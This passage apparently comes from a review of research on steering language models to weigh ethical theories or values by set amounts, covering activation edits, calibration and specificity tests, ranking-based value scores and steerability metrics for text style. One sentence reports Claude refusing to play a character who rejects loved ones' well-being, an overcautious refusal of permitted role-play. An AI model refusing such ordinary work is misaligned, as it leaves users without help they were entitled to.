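| Editing the most predictive attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Editing one late layer, with directions from prompts that name a theory | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |

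The paper reports errors of 9.69 and 16.34 points for the late-layer method on the 100 dilemmas used to choose the layer. The test results imply the same errors to two decimals, so the table may cover only those 100 dilemmas instead of all 495. The method's lead over the others is probably too large for this to matter much.

Both competing steering methods used the same formula, so they also matched the requested balance exactly wherever they edited the stream. But the formula doesn't calibrate the output by itself. One variant of the full method kept the edits at every branch point and took the directions from prompts that named a theory, without any blocking. On Llama, a 50/50 balance inside the network then produced 97% utilitarian names, and even a request for 0% produced 50%. The choice of directions matters at least as much as the formula. So does the number of layers, since editing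 only layer 17 raised Llama's error to 10.3 points.

The full method has the highest rank correlations of the four methods, at 0.966 for Llama and 0.928 for Vicuna, but it does less well on monotonicity. Raising the weight lowered the utilitarian score in 0.6% of steps on Llama and 3.5% on Vicuna. The Vicuna figure is about 170 of 4,950 steps, the worst result of the four methods on that model. On Yi, even the average utilitarian score over all dilemmas falls slightly when the requested weight rises from 10% to 20%.

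Vicuna also needed an extra step, because with the edit alone its answers did not reliably distinguish requests for more than 50% utilitarianism from requests for less. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a switch that, before the edit is made, blocks the deontological path if the request is above 50% and the utilitarian path otherwise. This improved the calibration substantially, but they don't know why Vicuna needed the switch, so nobody can predict which other models would.

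Such differences between models are common in this kind of work. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* built a vector for the contrast between deontology and consequentialism in two models. The vector shifted moral reasoning as predicted in Mistral-7B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B.

Three further experiments on Llama tested whether the results depend on the data. The mean error was 3.3 points when the directions came from a new set of 14,167 Reddit dilemmas, 6.1 points on DailyDilemmas, a smaller collection of everyday moral problems, and 7.9 points when justice replaced deontology. The larger errors come mostly from a jump between requests of 40% and 50%, where the utilitarian share rose from 23% to 54% on DailyDilemmas and from 23% to 62% in the justice experiment. Yuan and colleagues call these results consistent with the main ones, but only the direction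 of change matches, not its size.

### Calibrated reasoning or calibrated words

All these shares are based on counts of names, so here too a model could score well without any moral reasoning. This worry is greater here because the method chooses which units to block using the same words that the score counts.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026) found something similar in a different area. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, they studied a small Llama model that never recognised a contradiction. Applying a steering vector only to the contradictions raised its accuracy on them from 0 to 100%. But applying the vector to problems that the model had been solving 99.6% of the time lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" there too. On three other tests, adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" matched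 the vector's accuracy. The vector worked when they added it only at the final label, and had no effect when they added it only during the reasoning before the label.

Their vector acted at layer 13 of 16, close to the output, whereas the edits for ethical theories begin early in the network and act on every word. These edits may therefore do more than change a label. Comparing them with simply raising the score of "utilitarianism" would be an easy test, but Yuan and colleagues don't report this comparison.

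In the moral experiments, the next-word shares differ from the theory names in the finished answers by only about one point on average, for all three models. This makes it less of a concern here that, as *My Answer is C* (2024) found, the probabilities of a model's first word can badly misrepresent the answer it goes on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) also strongly cautions against relying on those probabilities alone. The agreement shows that the models write the names their probabilities predict, but not that their reasons match those names.

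The best evidence that the weights affect more than the names of theories comes from a test that doesn't use those names. Yuan and colleagues asked Llama which principle should take priority in general. Option A was never to violate rights or duties, and option B was to maximise overall welfare even if that sometimes means violating a right. Making the word "utilitarianism" more likely wouldn't, on its own, make a model write "B". At a requested 70% utilitarianism, Llama chose B in 72.7% of 495 answers. At 60%, it chose B 60.2% of the time. The mean error over all eleven settings was 4.8 points.

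The 495 answers are repeated draws from one question, so each setting measures only a single probability. Llama didn't have to apply either principle to a case. The paper doesn't mention swapping the two options, so the edit might have favoured the letter B whatever it stood for.

The human check, in which annotators accepted 81% of Llama's justifications and 85% of Vicuna's, tests fidelity more directly. With only 100 sentences per model, each figure has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. A greater problem is that the annotators could see the name. Swapping some of the names as a control would have shown how often annotators accept a sentence under the wrong name.

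Even at face value, 81% would narrow the range of control. Suppose that mismatches are equally common for both names, and that every mismatched justification belongs to the other theory. At a requested 70% on Llama, the share of utilitarian reasons would be

0.723 × 81% + 0.277 × 19% = 64%

and over the whole scale the share would run from about 20% to 80%, although the names run from 1% to 99%. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, who scored the reasons in whole answers, report a weaker effect still: a similar direction separated the theories only about a tenth as well as a prompt did.

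The annotators also didn't judge the verdicts. The edits are already active when the model writes its verdict, so they could change the verdict too. Every answer Yuan and colleagues collected contains a verdict, but they don't report whether the edits changed it. If the verdicts hardly changed, raising utilitarianism's weight from 30% to 70% would mainly affect which theory the model cites for a decision it would have made anyway.

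Other experiments show that editing a model's internals can change its moral verdicts. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that separates questions about a social rule from questions about outcomes. Adding this direction multiplied the odds of the answer "acceptable" by about 7.6 on rule questions where the act was permissible, and roughly halved them on the matching outcome questions. But a changed verdict doesn't prove that the model's moral reasoning changed, either. On 32 newly worded questions, a probe on the same activations correctly classified questions as rule or outcome only 59% of the time, compared with 75% for a simple list of keywords.

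Yuan and colleagues defend counting names by arguing that free text is hard to grade by degree. They contrast their measure with previous work on political views, which had GPT-4o rate free text on a seven-point scale and annotated only 21 samples by hand. They use the fixed opening phrase only for evaluation, and they claim to control the model's perspective, not its verdict.

For Llama, the results support such a claim only about the perspective the model names. Grading by degree is difficult, but some useful tests don't require it. Readers could compare two answers to the same dilemma, one written at 40% and one at 60%, with the opening phrase removed, and say which is more utilitarian. If they did no better than chance, the edit would be calibrating little beyond which perspective the model names.

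## Do steering vectors deliver the theory they are named after?

Researchers name a steering vector after the instructions or examples used to create it. A "utilitarian" vector may well make answers more utilitarian, but it could also make them more Kantian by getting the model to say more about ethics. A user who asked for 70% utilitarianism would then get more moral reasoning of every kind, in roughly the same proportions as before.

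*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) was an early attempt to steer a model between the two theories. It used Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, and two sentences. One stated that only moral duties matter, whatever the consequences, and the other stated the reverse. The method measures how similar the model's activations for a dilemma are to its activations for each sentence. It then multiplies the dilemma's activations by 1 plus the similarity to the target sentence minus the similarity to the other. If those similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, the activations are multiplied by 1.2.

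The dilemma was whether to report a parent's crime. In the published examples, Gemma recommended reporting the parent whichever way it was steered, but its reasons emphasized duties or consequences as intended. Two larger models then sorted the answers into eight schools of ethics, and the counts also shifted as intended. But Xu and Sun point out that one label per answer can't show that an answer applies both theories more strongly.

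### The rival theory's vector as a control

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering or with a random vector. Xu and Sun argue that neither comparison is enough. An instruction to reason as a Kantian differs from a neutral instruction in two ways: it includes a theory, and that theory is Kant's. A vector computed from that contrast contains both differences, while a random vector contains neither, so beating a random vector doesn't show which difference caused the effect. Xu and Sun's competing-target test uses a closer control, the vector built in exactly the same way for the rival theory.

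Xu and Sun ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The situations came from MoReBench and from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of scenarios with two possible actions. They used 64 situations to build the vectors, four to settle the details and eight new ones for the main test. For each of the 64, they recorded the activations at layer 20 of 32, at the end of the prompt, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons and once with a request that also named and defined a theory. The average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length 1, is that theory's vector.

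Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. It gave no points for merely naming the theory. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented set of scores for one situation.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
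|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Kantian vector | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Utilitarian vector | 4/6 | 4/6 |

Selectivity is the change in the target theory's score minus the change in the rival's. For the Kantian vector it is 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. The utilitarian vector raises both scores by one point, so its selectivity is 0.

Specificity is a theory's score under its own vector minus its score under the other theory's vector. The Kantian score is 5/6 under the Kantian vector and 4/6 under the utilitarian one, so the Kantian specificity is 1/6. The utilitarian score is 4/6 under both, so the utilitarian specificity is 0. The Kantian vector raised the Kantian score by two points, but the utilitarian vector also raised it by one.

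Xu and Sun report the average of the two specificities, here 1/12, because one vector may just be stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raised both scores by two points and the utilitarian vector raised both by one. Neither vector would favour its own theory, but the Kantian specificity would be +1 point and the utilitarian specificity −1 point. Their average would be zero, as it should be. The average specificity always equals the average of the two selectivities, because the scores without steering cancel.

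### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

An ordinary significance test may find no difference only because there was too little data. An equivalence test is stricter, because the researcher picks the smallest difference that would matter and checks whether the data rule out a difference that large.

Xu and Sun set this margin at 1/12 (0.083), or half a rubric point, which is also the smallest gain they would count as useful. They drew random samples from the eight situations 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, to calculate a 95% upper confidence bound on the average specificity. For one set of Llama vectors, the estimate was 0.033 and the upper bound was 0.054. Those vectors count as "below 1/12" because the bound is below the margin and a second statistical test agreed. If the bound had been above the margin, the result would have been "undetermined", or "framework-specific"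 if the estimate had also reached the margin and passed two further checks.

They fixed the margin, the vectors and the analysis before they had any scores for the eight new situations. Three vectors raised their own theory's score by 0.09 or 0.10 on the four situations used to settle the details, but lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07 on the eight new ones.

### Instructions separated the theories and vectors did not

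Xu and Sun tested three ways of computing the vectors, each at two strengths, in three models. All six combinations fell below the margin in every model. Xu and Sun then repeated the test on 24 more situations, using the averaged vectors at the higher strength.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of a prompt that names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Selectivity of a prompt that also defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
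| Steering, highest upper bound (8 situations) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Steering, average specificity (32 situations) | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Word-for-word identical answers, lower strength | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Word-for-word identical answers, higher strength | 5% | 8% | 31% |

A selectivity of 1 would mean that every answer got full marks for the requested theory and none for the other. Prompting came close to this, so even fairly small models can switch their stated reasons from one theory to the other when told to. Steering's selectivity was less than 3% of prompting's.

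The six combinations are not fully independent, because the three ways of computing a vector gave nearly the same result. The strengths were also low. Depending on the model, they were at most a sixth to a half of the shift that the instructions cause in the activations. At those strengths the vectors barely changed the scores. In 14 of 15 comparisons the total change in the two scores was smaller than 1/12, so the vectors' effects could differ only slightly.

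The tests at higher strengths are therefore more informative, but their results are less clear. At the natural strength, where the vector is as long as the shift caused by the instructions, average specificity was 0.02 or 0.03 in every model, but only Llama's was clearly below the margin. At twice that strength, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo. OLMo's figure is above the margin, but both of its vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further while also making the answers worse. Some difference between the vectors may well exist at these strengths, but the largest is only about a sixth of what a prompt achieves.

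Trying other layers changed little. Only one of the 24 combinations of model, layer and strength reached the margin. It was in Llama at layer 26, and the result did not recur at neighbouring layers.

The identical answers are useful evidence because identifying them doesn't require an evaluator. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered answer, so two vectors named after rival theories had changed the text in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer, so neither vector had changed the text. But identical answers aren't sufficient evidence on their own. If 59% of pairs are identical, the other 41% could in principle have a specificity of 1, which would make the average 0.41, five times the margin.

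The scores have a weakness on the Kantian side. In one example, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and could either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer appealed to fairness, best practice and the risk of harming an innocent student, and the evaluator gave it five of six points for both theories. That seems generous, since the answer neither states a maxim nor adds up welfare. With the Kantian instruction, the scores were six and zero. With either vector, they stayed at five and five.

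Xu and Sun had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore a large subset of the answers. Its utilitarian scores correlated moderately with the first evaluator's, at 0.43 to 0.68. Its Kantian scores correlated only weakly, at 0.22 to 0.34, and averaged 0.26 to 0.39 lower. Every steering result that both evaluators scored fell below the margin on both sets of scores. The evaluators can clearly detect the large differences that instructions make, but it seems doubtful that they could detect a small change in how Kantian an answer is. No human readers checked the scores.

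### What the two vectors have in common

Xu and Sun trace the result to the vectors themselves. Any two vectors split exactly into a shared part s and a specific part d:

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

The Kantian vector v_K is then s + d, and the utilitarian vector v_U is s − d. In a two-dimensional example, v_K could be (9, 2) and v_U could be (9, −2). The shared part s is then (9, 0), and the specific part d is (0, 2). Each vector's squared length is 81 + 4 = 85, and the specific part accounts for 4/85, or 4.7%. The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the specific part accounts for only 5 to 8% of their squared length.

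This is bad news for anyone who hopes to set weights by mixing two such vectors. With a requested weight of p on utilitarianism, the mixture is

p·v_U + (1 − p)·v_K = s + (1 − 2p)·d

The shared part stays at full strength whatever the weight. In the example, 70% utilitarianism gives (9, −0.8) and 30% gives (9, 0.8). Across the whole scale, the first number stays at 9 and the second only moves between −2 and 2, so most of what the slider does to the model is the same at every setting.

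The instruction's position in the prompt affected the vector more than the theory it named did. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.90. Two vectors for the same theory were less similar, at 0.70 to 0.84, when one was built with the instruction before the situation and the other with it after.

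The shared part appears to represent a general request to apply a theory. It is similar in direction to the shift caused by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory, and less similar to the shift caused by a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contain it. It may not be specific to ethics, since the part shared by an economic and a legal perspective had a similarity of about 0.7 to it.

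But when Xu and Sun added the shared part alone, answers became more Kantian relative to utilitarian, by a seventh to a third of the effect of prompting. Random vectors of the same length produced about a tenth of the prompting effect, because they lowered the utilitarian score without changing the Kantian one. The shared part had a clearly stronger effect than a random vector only in OLMo. Answers may shift this way because disturbing the model removes the more detailed discussion of outcomes but leaves mentions of honesty and fairness, which can earn Kantian points. Because of this shift, someone who tested only the Kantian vector could easily conclude that it worked.

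Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone are a useful comparison, because if no vector could pass the test, failing it would reveal little about ethical theories. The two tone vectors had a similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part made up roughly 25 to 40% of their squared length. Each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice the natural strength, their average specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, which is well above the margin and a quarter to four tenths of what tone instructions achieved. Vectors built this way can therefore produce the effect they are named after when the two instructions differ enough.

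### Steering along the difference

One way to remove the shared part is to steer along d alone, in one direction for Kantianism and the opposite direction for utilitarianism. At its natural strength, d recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. A random vector with the same length as the original theory vectors recovered as much.

The direction recovered more of prompting's selectivity at higher doses. At up to four times the natural strength, it recovered a quarter to four tenths, and the answers stayed about as coherent and accurate as before. A random vector of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times, the direction recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the quality of their answers fell too far, and OLMo kept writing until it hit the length limit. A slider built on this direction would cover well under half the range that instructions cover. This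 estimate may be too high, because the second evaluator scored some of the edits along this direction at or below zero.

Xu and Sun then checked whether the cause was a poorly chosen vector. For each test situation, they took the model's layer 20 activations under the real instruction, subtracted those under the neutral prompt, and added the difference. This vector was fitted as closely as possible, but it recovered no more than the general one. Next they replaced the activations at the last word of the prompt, at every layer, with those from the prompt that defined the theory. This gave the model exactly the same probabilities for its first word as the instruction would have. But the rest of the answer recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity, and in 16 of 48 cases the Kantian and utilitarian replacements led to identical answers.

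This makes sense because a transformer's attention heads can attend to the words of an instruction in the prompt each time the model writes another word. A replacement at one position supplies only a summary of the instruction. Changes at many positions, or small trained additions to the model, might do better, but Xu and Sun didn't test them.

### Other evidence on how models represent moral theories

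Several studies have looked for moral theories inside models without trying to set how much weight each theory gets. Their results are consistent with a large common component but differ on what that component is.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* attributes the common component to endorsement, or how strongly the model approves of an act. Steering within this common region changed the model's approval about as much as it changed the emphasis on particular theories, and answers still drew on several theories at once. The region already exists in models that have not been trained as assistants, and later training on example answers reshapes it. Because a request to apply a theory is different from a tendency to approve, the two studies may have found different common components, each produced by the contrast used to look for it.

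The size of the overlap also seems to depend on what researchers compare. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined six "moral foundations", broad concerns such as respect for authority. The directions for these foundations had an average similarity of 0.23 to 0.27, far below the 0.85 to 0.90 for the two theory vectors. All the similarities were positive, though, which suggests that the foundations also share a small common component.

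Other work found more separation between the theories but had trouble showing that it reflected moral differences. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Weilun Xu, who later co-wrote the steering study, Alexander Rusnak and Frédéric Kaplan tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one part of the ETHICS dataset and tested it on another. A deontology probe classified 67% of virtue items correctly, while a common-sense probe classified 51% of justice items correctly, which is about chance. If the models had only a single scale from good to bad, each probe should have worked about equally well on every part of the dataset.

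Follow-up checks weakened that conclusion. The probes often changed their predictions when the researchers reworded a scenario without changing its meaning, so they had partly learned the dataset's wording. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make its moral answers more accurate. A direction can therefore identify a theory's test items well without being useful for steering the model towards that theory.

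Shi contrasted questions about rules directly with questions about outcomes, so that a request common to both would largely cancel out. Shi also deliberately avoided naming the theories, reasoning that a model can distinguish two ways of asking without adopting either theory. In Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting direction shifted verdicts about 2.3 times as far as random directions did. Shi then tested ten pairs of questions whose correct answers were opposite depending on whether they asked about the rule or the outcome. Steering raised the number of correct answers on the rule questions from four to seven and left it at eight on the outcome questions. This is the hoped-for pattern, but it rests on three changed answers. When a prompt favoured neither kind of question, the model's position along the direction was unrelated to the style of reasoning it then used (r = −0.06).

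### How this fits with the calibrated result

Yuan and colleagues brought Llama-2's naming of theories to within 2.2 points of the requested weights on average. Xu and Sun later found that vectors for the two theories were nearly interchangeable. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differed. Xu and Sun used newer models, edited mainly one layer where Yuan and colleagues edited 25 in Llama-2, and scored reasons instead of names. They also derived their main vectors by contrasting each theory with a neutral prompt instead of with the other theory.

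The papers partly agree on which directions to use. Yuan and colleagues found that directions taken from prompts that name a theory calibrated badly, and Xu and Sun found that such prompts produce vectors that mostly capture what the theories have in common.

The number of layers edited probably explains less of the gap between the two studies than it seems to. Even Yuan and colleagues' single-layer comparison method raised Llama-2's share of utilitarian names from 15% to 84% as the requested weight went from 0 to 100%. Xu and Sun's single-layer edits achieved at most 40% of prompting's effect on reasons, and they found that editing three layers together had much the same effect as editing one layer more strongly. The choice of models and the strength of the edits could account for some of the gap. Names may also be easier to change than reasons, especially with an edit close to the output.

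The two measures respond differently to the same change. If steering doubles the probability of both theories' names, the utilitarian share stays the same, so it doesn't reflect a general push towards ethical theory. Xu and Sun's separate scores would reflect such a push in the reasons. But an edit that only swapped one theory's name for the other would change the share a lot without changing their scores.

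Xu and Sun's rubric also deliberately gives no credit for reaching the verdict a theory supports. A vector that changed the daughter's advice from telling the truth to lying, with equally mixed reasons for both, would therefore score zero on their test.

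## Graded steering of values and of text style

Few researchers have asked a model to give an ethical theory a particular percentage weight. More have asked for a certain amount of something simpler, such as a single value or a reading level, and measured the size and direction of the change in the output. Their methods would also suit tests of theory weights, and testers should expect to see the same kinds of failure that these researchers found.

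Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, wanted to know whether a model can express values such as benevolence and security as strongly or slightly as a user requests, or reject them on request. To find out, they first needed a way to measure how strongly a text expresses a value.

### Ranking texts instead of rating them

Kim and colleagues found that language models give unstable ratings of how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. They had several models rate 10,000 texts per value on a scale from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports). The models disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed the value. Rewording the instructions changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

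Part of the problem is that a score of +5 has no fixed meaning. Suppose one judge rates three texts 8, 5 and 1, and a harsher judge rates them 4, 1 and −3. The judges agree on the order and the gaps, but they give the third text opposite signs. Ranking the texts keeps the order and removes differences between the judges' scales. With scores based on rankings, sign disagreements fell to 29% of texts, which is still a lot, and the effect of rewording fell to 2.3 points.

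A ranking contains no numbers, so the method compares each new answer with anchor texts that already have scores. For benevolence, a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5, and one about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5. A judge model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, receives the answer and five anchors from different parts of the scale and ranks all six from most supportive to most opposed. It does this three times with different anchors.

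The Plackett-Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings, turns the results into a score θ for each text. Each text has a strength s = e^θ, and the model treats a ranking as a series of draws. The chance that a text takes first place is its strength divided by the total strength of all the texts. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining texts, and so on.

Take two anchors with strengths 8 and 1, and an answer of unknown strength s that the judge ranks between them. The probability of that ranking is

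8/(8 + s + 1) × s/(s + 1)

This comes to 0.485 for s = 2, 0.500 for s = 3 and 0.492 for s = 4. The estimate is exactly 3, the strength that makes the observed ranking most probable. On the scale of θ, the anchors are at 2.1 and 0 and the answer is at 1.1, roughly halfway between them. If a second ranking put the answer above both anchors, the estimate would rise to 10.7, and the method would then cap it at 8, the highest anchor.

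Twenty-five people helped check the scores. The scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for four models that rated texts directly. In pairwise comparisons, people agreed with the scores 85% of the time. When people disagreed with the scores, the two scores in the pair tended to be close, with an average gap of 2.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the other pairs.

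Each value has its own scale, so +4 on benevolence and +4 on power may not be equally strong, and Kim and colleagues warn against assuming they are. Comparing scores for two values therefore raises a similar problem to comparing utilitarian with deontological scores. Ranking can show that an answer has become more benevolent, but not that it is 70% benevolence and 30% power.

### Asking for more or less of a value

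The main experiment covered ten models, 32 values and 500 questions. Twelve of the values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, six are moral foundations such as loyalty, seven are kinds of rights, and seven are duties from philosopher W. D. Ross's moral theory, such as keeping promises and doing good. For each value, the prompt told the model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects it. Kim and colleagues coded these strengths as +2, +1, −1 and −2, and measured how much each one changed the score relative to the model's unsteered answer.

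Prompts changed models' support for many values a good deal in both directions, but raising support was often easier than lowering it. Models reliably expressed more support for pleasure-seeking and for most of the rights when the prompt asked for it, but their support fell little when the prompt asked for less. Security was easier to lower than to raise, because unsteered answers already endorsed it strongly. Support for conformity hardly changed in either direction.

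A smaller test roughly indicates how strong the resistance can be. It also compared naming a value directly with naming two narrower or related values that roughly add up to it.

| Average score, −10 to +10 | Reject the value | Embrace the value | Reject its components | Embrace its components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −3.3 | 6.5 | −3.7 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | 4.7 | 7.1 | −1.7 | 7.5 |
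| Face (public image) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Humility | 2.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Answers from a character who rejects conformity still scored +4.7, only 2.4 points below those from a character who embraces it. Describing conformity by its components, obeying rules and not upsetting people, widened the gap to 9.2 points. Utilitarianism also combines separate claims, so a prompt that lists them might give better control over theory weights than the theory's name. This method isn't reliable, though, since for humility the components gave less control than the name.

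The models differed a lot in how far steering moved them. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions, while Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 moved moderately. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially on requests to reject benevolence or universalism, Schwartz's term for concern for all people and for nature. Gemma 3 27B, one of the most steerable models, was also the judge, so its own score may be biased. Replacing the judge changed the scores of unsteered answers only modestly.

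Published answers to one question suggest that models can resist steering in different ways. The question offers a choice between keeping a personal luxury and giving a large sum to charity. When the prompt described someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, Claude refused to play the part and Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Most of the others kept the luxury. Qwen3 gave the money away and explained, confusingly, that this went against the interests of the character's loved ones. A tester would have scored Qwen3's answer as generous based on the verdict alone, but as spiteful based on the reasons alone.

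Words such as "slightly" also limit how finely a prompt can set a strength. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a language model converted ten words for the size of a change into only five different numbers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all became 0.50, and "moderately" became 0.45.

The value prompts named no target score, so they can be used to test whether stronger requests produce larger shifts, but not whether the shifts are the right size. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) reports an experiment that did use numerical targets, requesting texts with set levels of emotion. The order was mostly right, with a correlation of 0.84 between requested and actual positivity, but each extra point requested added only 0.26 points. If theory weights behaved like this, raising a theory's requested weight from 30% to 70% would raise its actual share by about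 10 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues also found that steering worked about as well on questions that had little to do with the value as on closely related ones. This is a reason for caution about what the scores measure, because an adviser who really cared more about benevolence would bring it up more when someone's welfare was at stake than when it wasn't. The effect also faded in long conversations. When the prompt set a strong level of benevolence once, at the start of 100 questions, later answers drifted back towards neutral, so a user who sets weights at the beginning of a chat might have to repeat them.

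The evidence is a little more encouraging for simulation, because predictions can be checked against survey data. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for demographic groups from 5% of a survey's data and had three models predict each group's most common answers. Giving a model the profile raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points compared with just naming the group, so the value strengths in the profiles did affect the models' choices slightly.

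### Requesting several values at once

The next experiment combined two values at strengths of (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −2). When the two values were similar, the shifts roughly followed the requested proportions. A request for (2, 1) moved the first value further than the second, and (1, 2) did the reverse.

Opposed values didn't combine in this way. A model that follows a request to reject both conformity and pleasure-seeking should lower both scores, but often one score fell sharply while the other hardly moved or even rose. This may have more to do with the values than with the models. A story about helping a stranger expresses both benevolence and universalism, but a character who defies convention is likely to be enjoying it, so rejecting one of two opposed values can look like support for the other.

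Kim and colleagues assigned five values the strengths +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in various orders. The value at +2 dominated the answers, and negative requests mostly weakened a value without reversing it. When universalism was at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up closer to neutral than to rejection. When universalism was at +2, conformity could fall even if the researchers requested more of it.

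Utilitarianism and deontology are like similar values when they favour the same act and like opposed values when they conflict. If theories combine as values do, a model might respond to a 70/30 weighting roughly in proportion in the first kind of case but let one theory dominate in the second. Testers should therefore report the two kinds of case separately, because an average over both could look acceptable even if the model failed to follow the weights in every dilemma where they mattered.

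But the value experiments can't establish that this would happen. Their prompts contained no percentages, and the strengths didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so an answer could express two values strongly at once. The scores also measure how much a text supports a value, not whether the decision follows from the requested mixture.

It can be reasonable for the strongest value to dominate. In one published example, the character strongly values pleasure, slightly values success and power, slightly rejects independence, and strongly rejects excitement. All six models whose answers appear in the paper had this character keep the luxury instead of giving to charity. That seems right for one person with those priorities.

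Ross's duties come closest to the case of weighting theories, because he held that people have several duties at once and must judge which matters most in the circumstances. One pair in the experiment was justice and beneficence. The daughter who cares about her father's comfort and her own honesty may be closer to Ross's view than to any mixture of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and a model could serve her by weighing two duties within a single theory.

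*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured "conditional steerability", which is how far a model's decisions move towards one of two conflicting values, as a fraction of the distance available. If a model favours self-esteem over safety in 60% of decisions, but in only 15% after reading about a character who puts safety first, it has moved 45 of the 60 available percentage points, so its steerability is 75%. Models with a strong initial preference for one value tended to be harder to steer towards the other (r = −0.24), and larger models were more steerable overall.

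The same dataset includes characters who endorse both values equally. For these characters, the correct answer to whether an act is acceptable is "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave that answer in 24% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 51%. Even a plain request for equal weights may therefore produce a one-sided verdict.

### Two ways to miss a target

A model can fall short of a requested change, or it can change something the user never mentioned. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors separately by having models rewrite texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas measure all four properties, so the scores don't depend on a judge model. The reading difficulty score, for instance, depends only on sentence length and syllables per word.

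Each property runs from 0 to 1, a range that covers the middle 95% of about 8,300 texts. For reading difficulty, this is from US school grade 2.8 to grade 12.9. Write r for the requested change and m for the actual change, each with one number per property. The steering error is the length of r − m. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the direction of r and a part at right angles to it:

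miscalibration = |(r − m)·r| / |r|²

orthogonality = |m⊥| / |m|

Here m⊥ is the part of m at right angles to r. Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as a fraction of the actual change.

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.5 harder to read, which is about five school grades, and no more or less formal. The rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. Then:

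- r = (0.5, 0) and m = (0.3, 0.4), so r − m = (0.2, −0.4).
- The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45.
- Miscalibration is (0.2 × 0.5)/0.5² = 0.4, because the rewrite fell 40% short.
- The actual change has a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Two more invented rewrites show why the total error isn't enough.

| Actual change (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
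|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.62 |

The last two rewrites have the same total error. One barely changed the text, and the other made it exactly as difficult as requested but much too formal.

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change, so a score of 0.8 means that the two differed in direction by 53°. The score doesn't depend on the size of the change. A rewrite that changed by only (0.03, 0.04) would also score 0.8, although hardly any reader would notice the extra formality. Testers should therefore also report the raw size of a side effect.

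### Better amounts, persistent side effects

The main test consisted of 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four properties. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the properties at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion one. But side effects remained severe in every model. Even the best median orthogonality was 0.718, or about 46° away from the requested direction.

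Harder texts often became more formal as a side effect. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. This resembles the result for values, where similar pairs combined well and opposed pairs did not.

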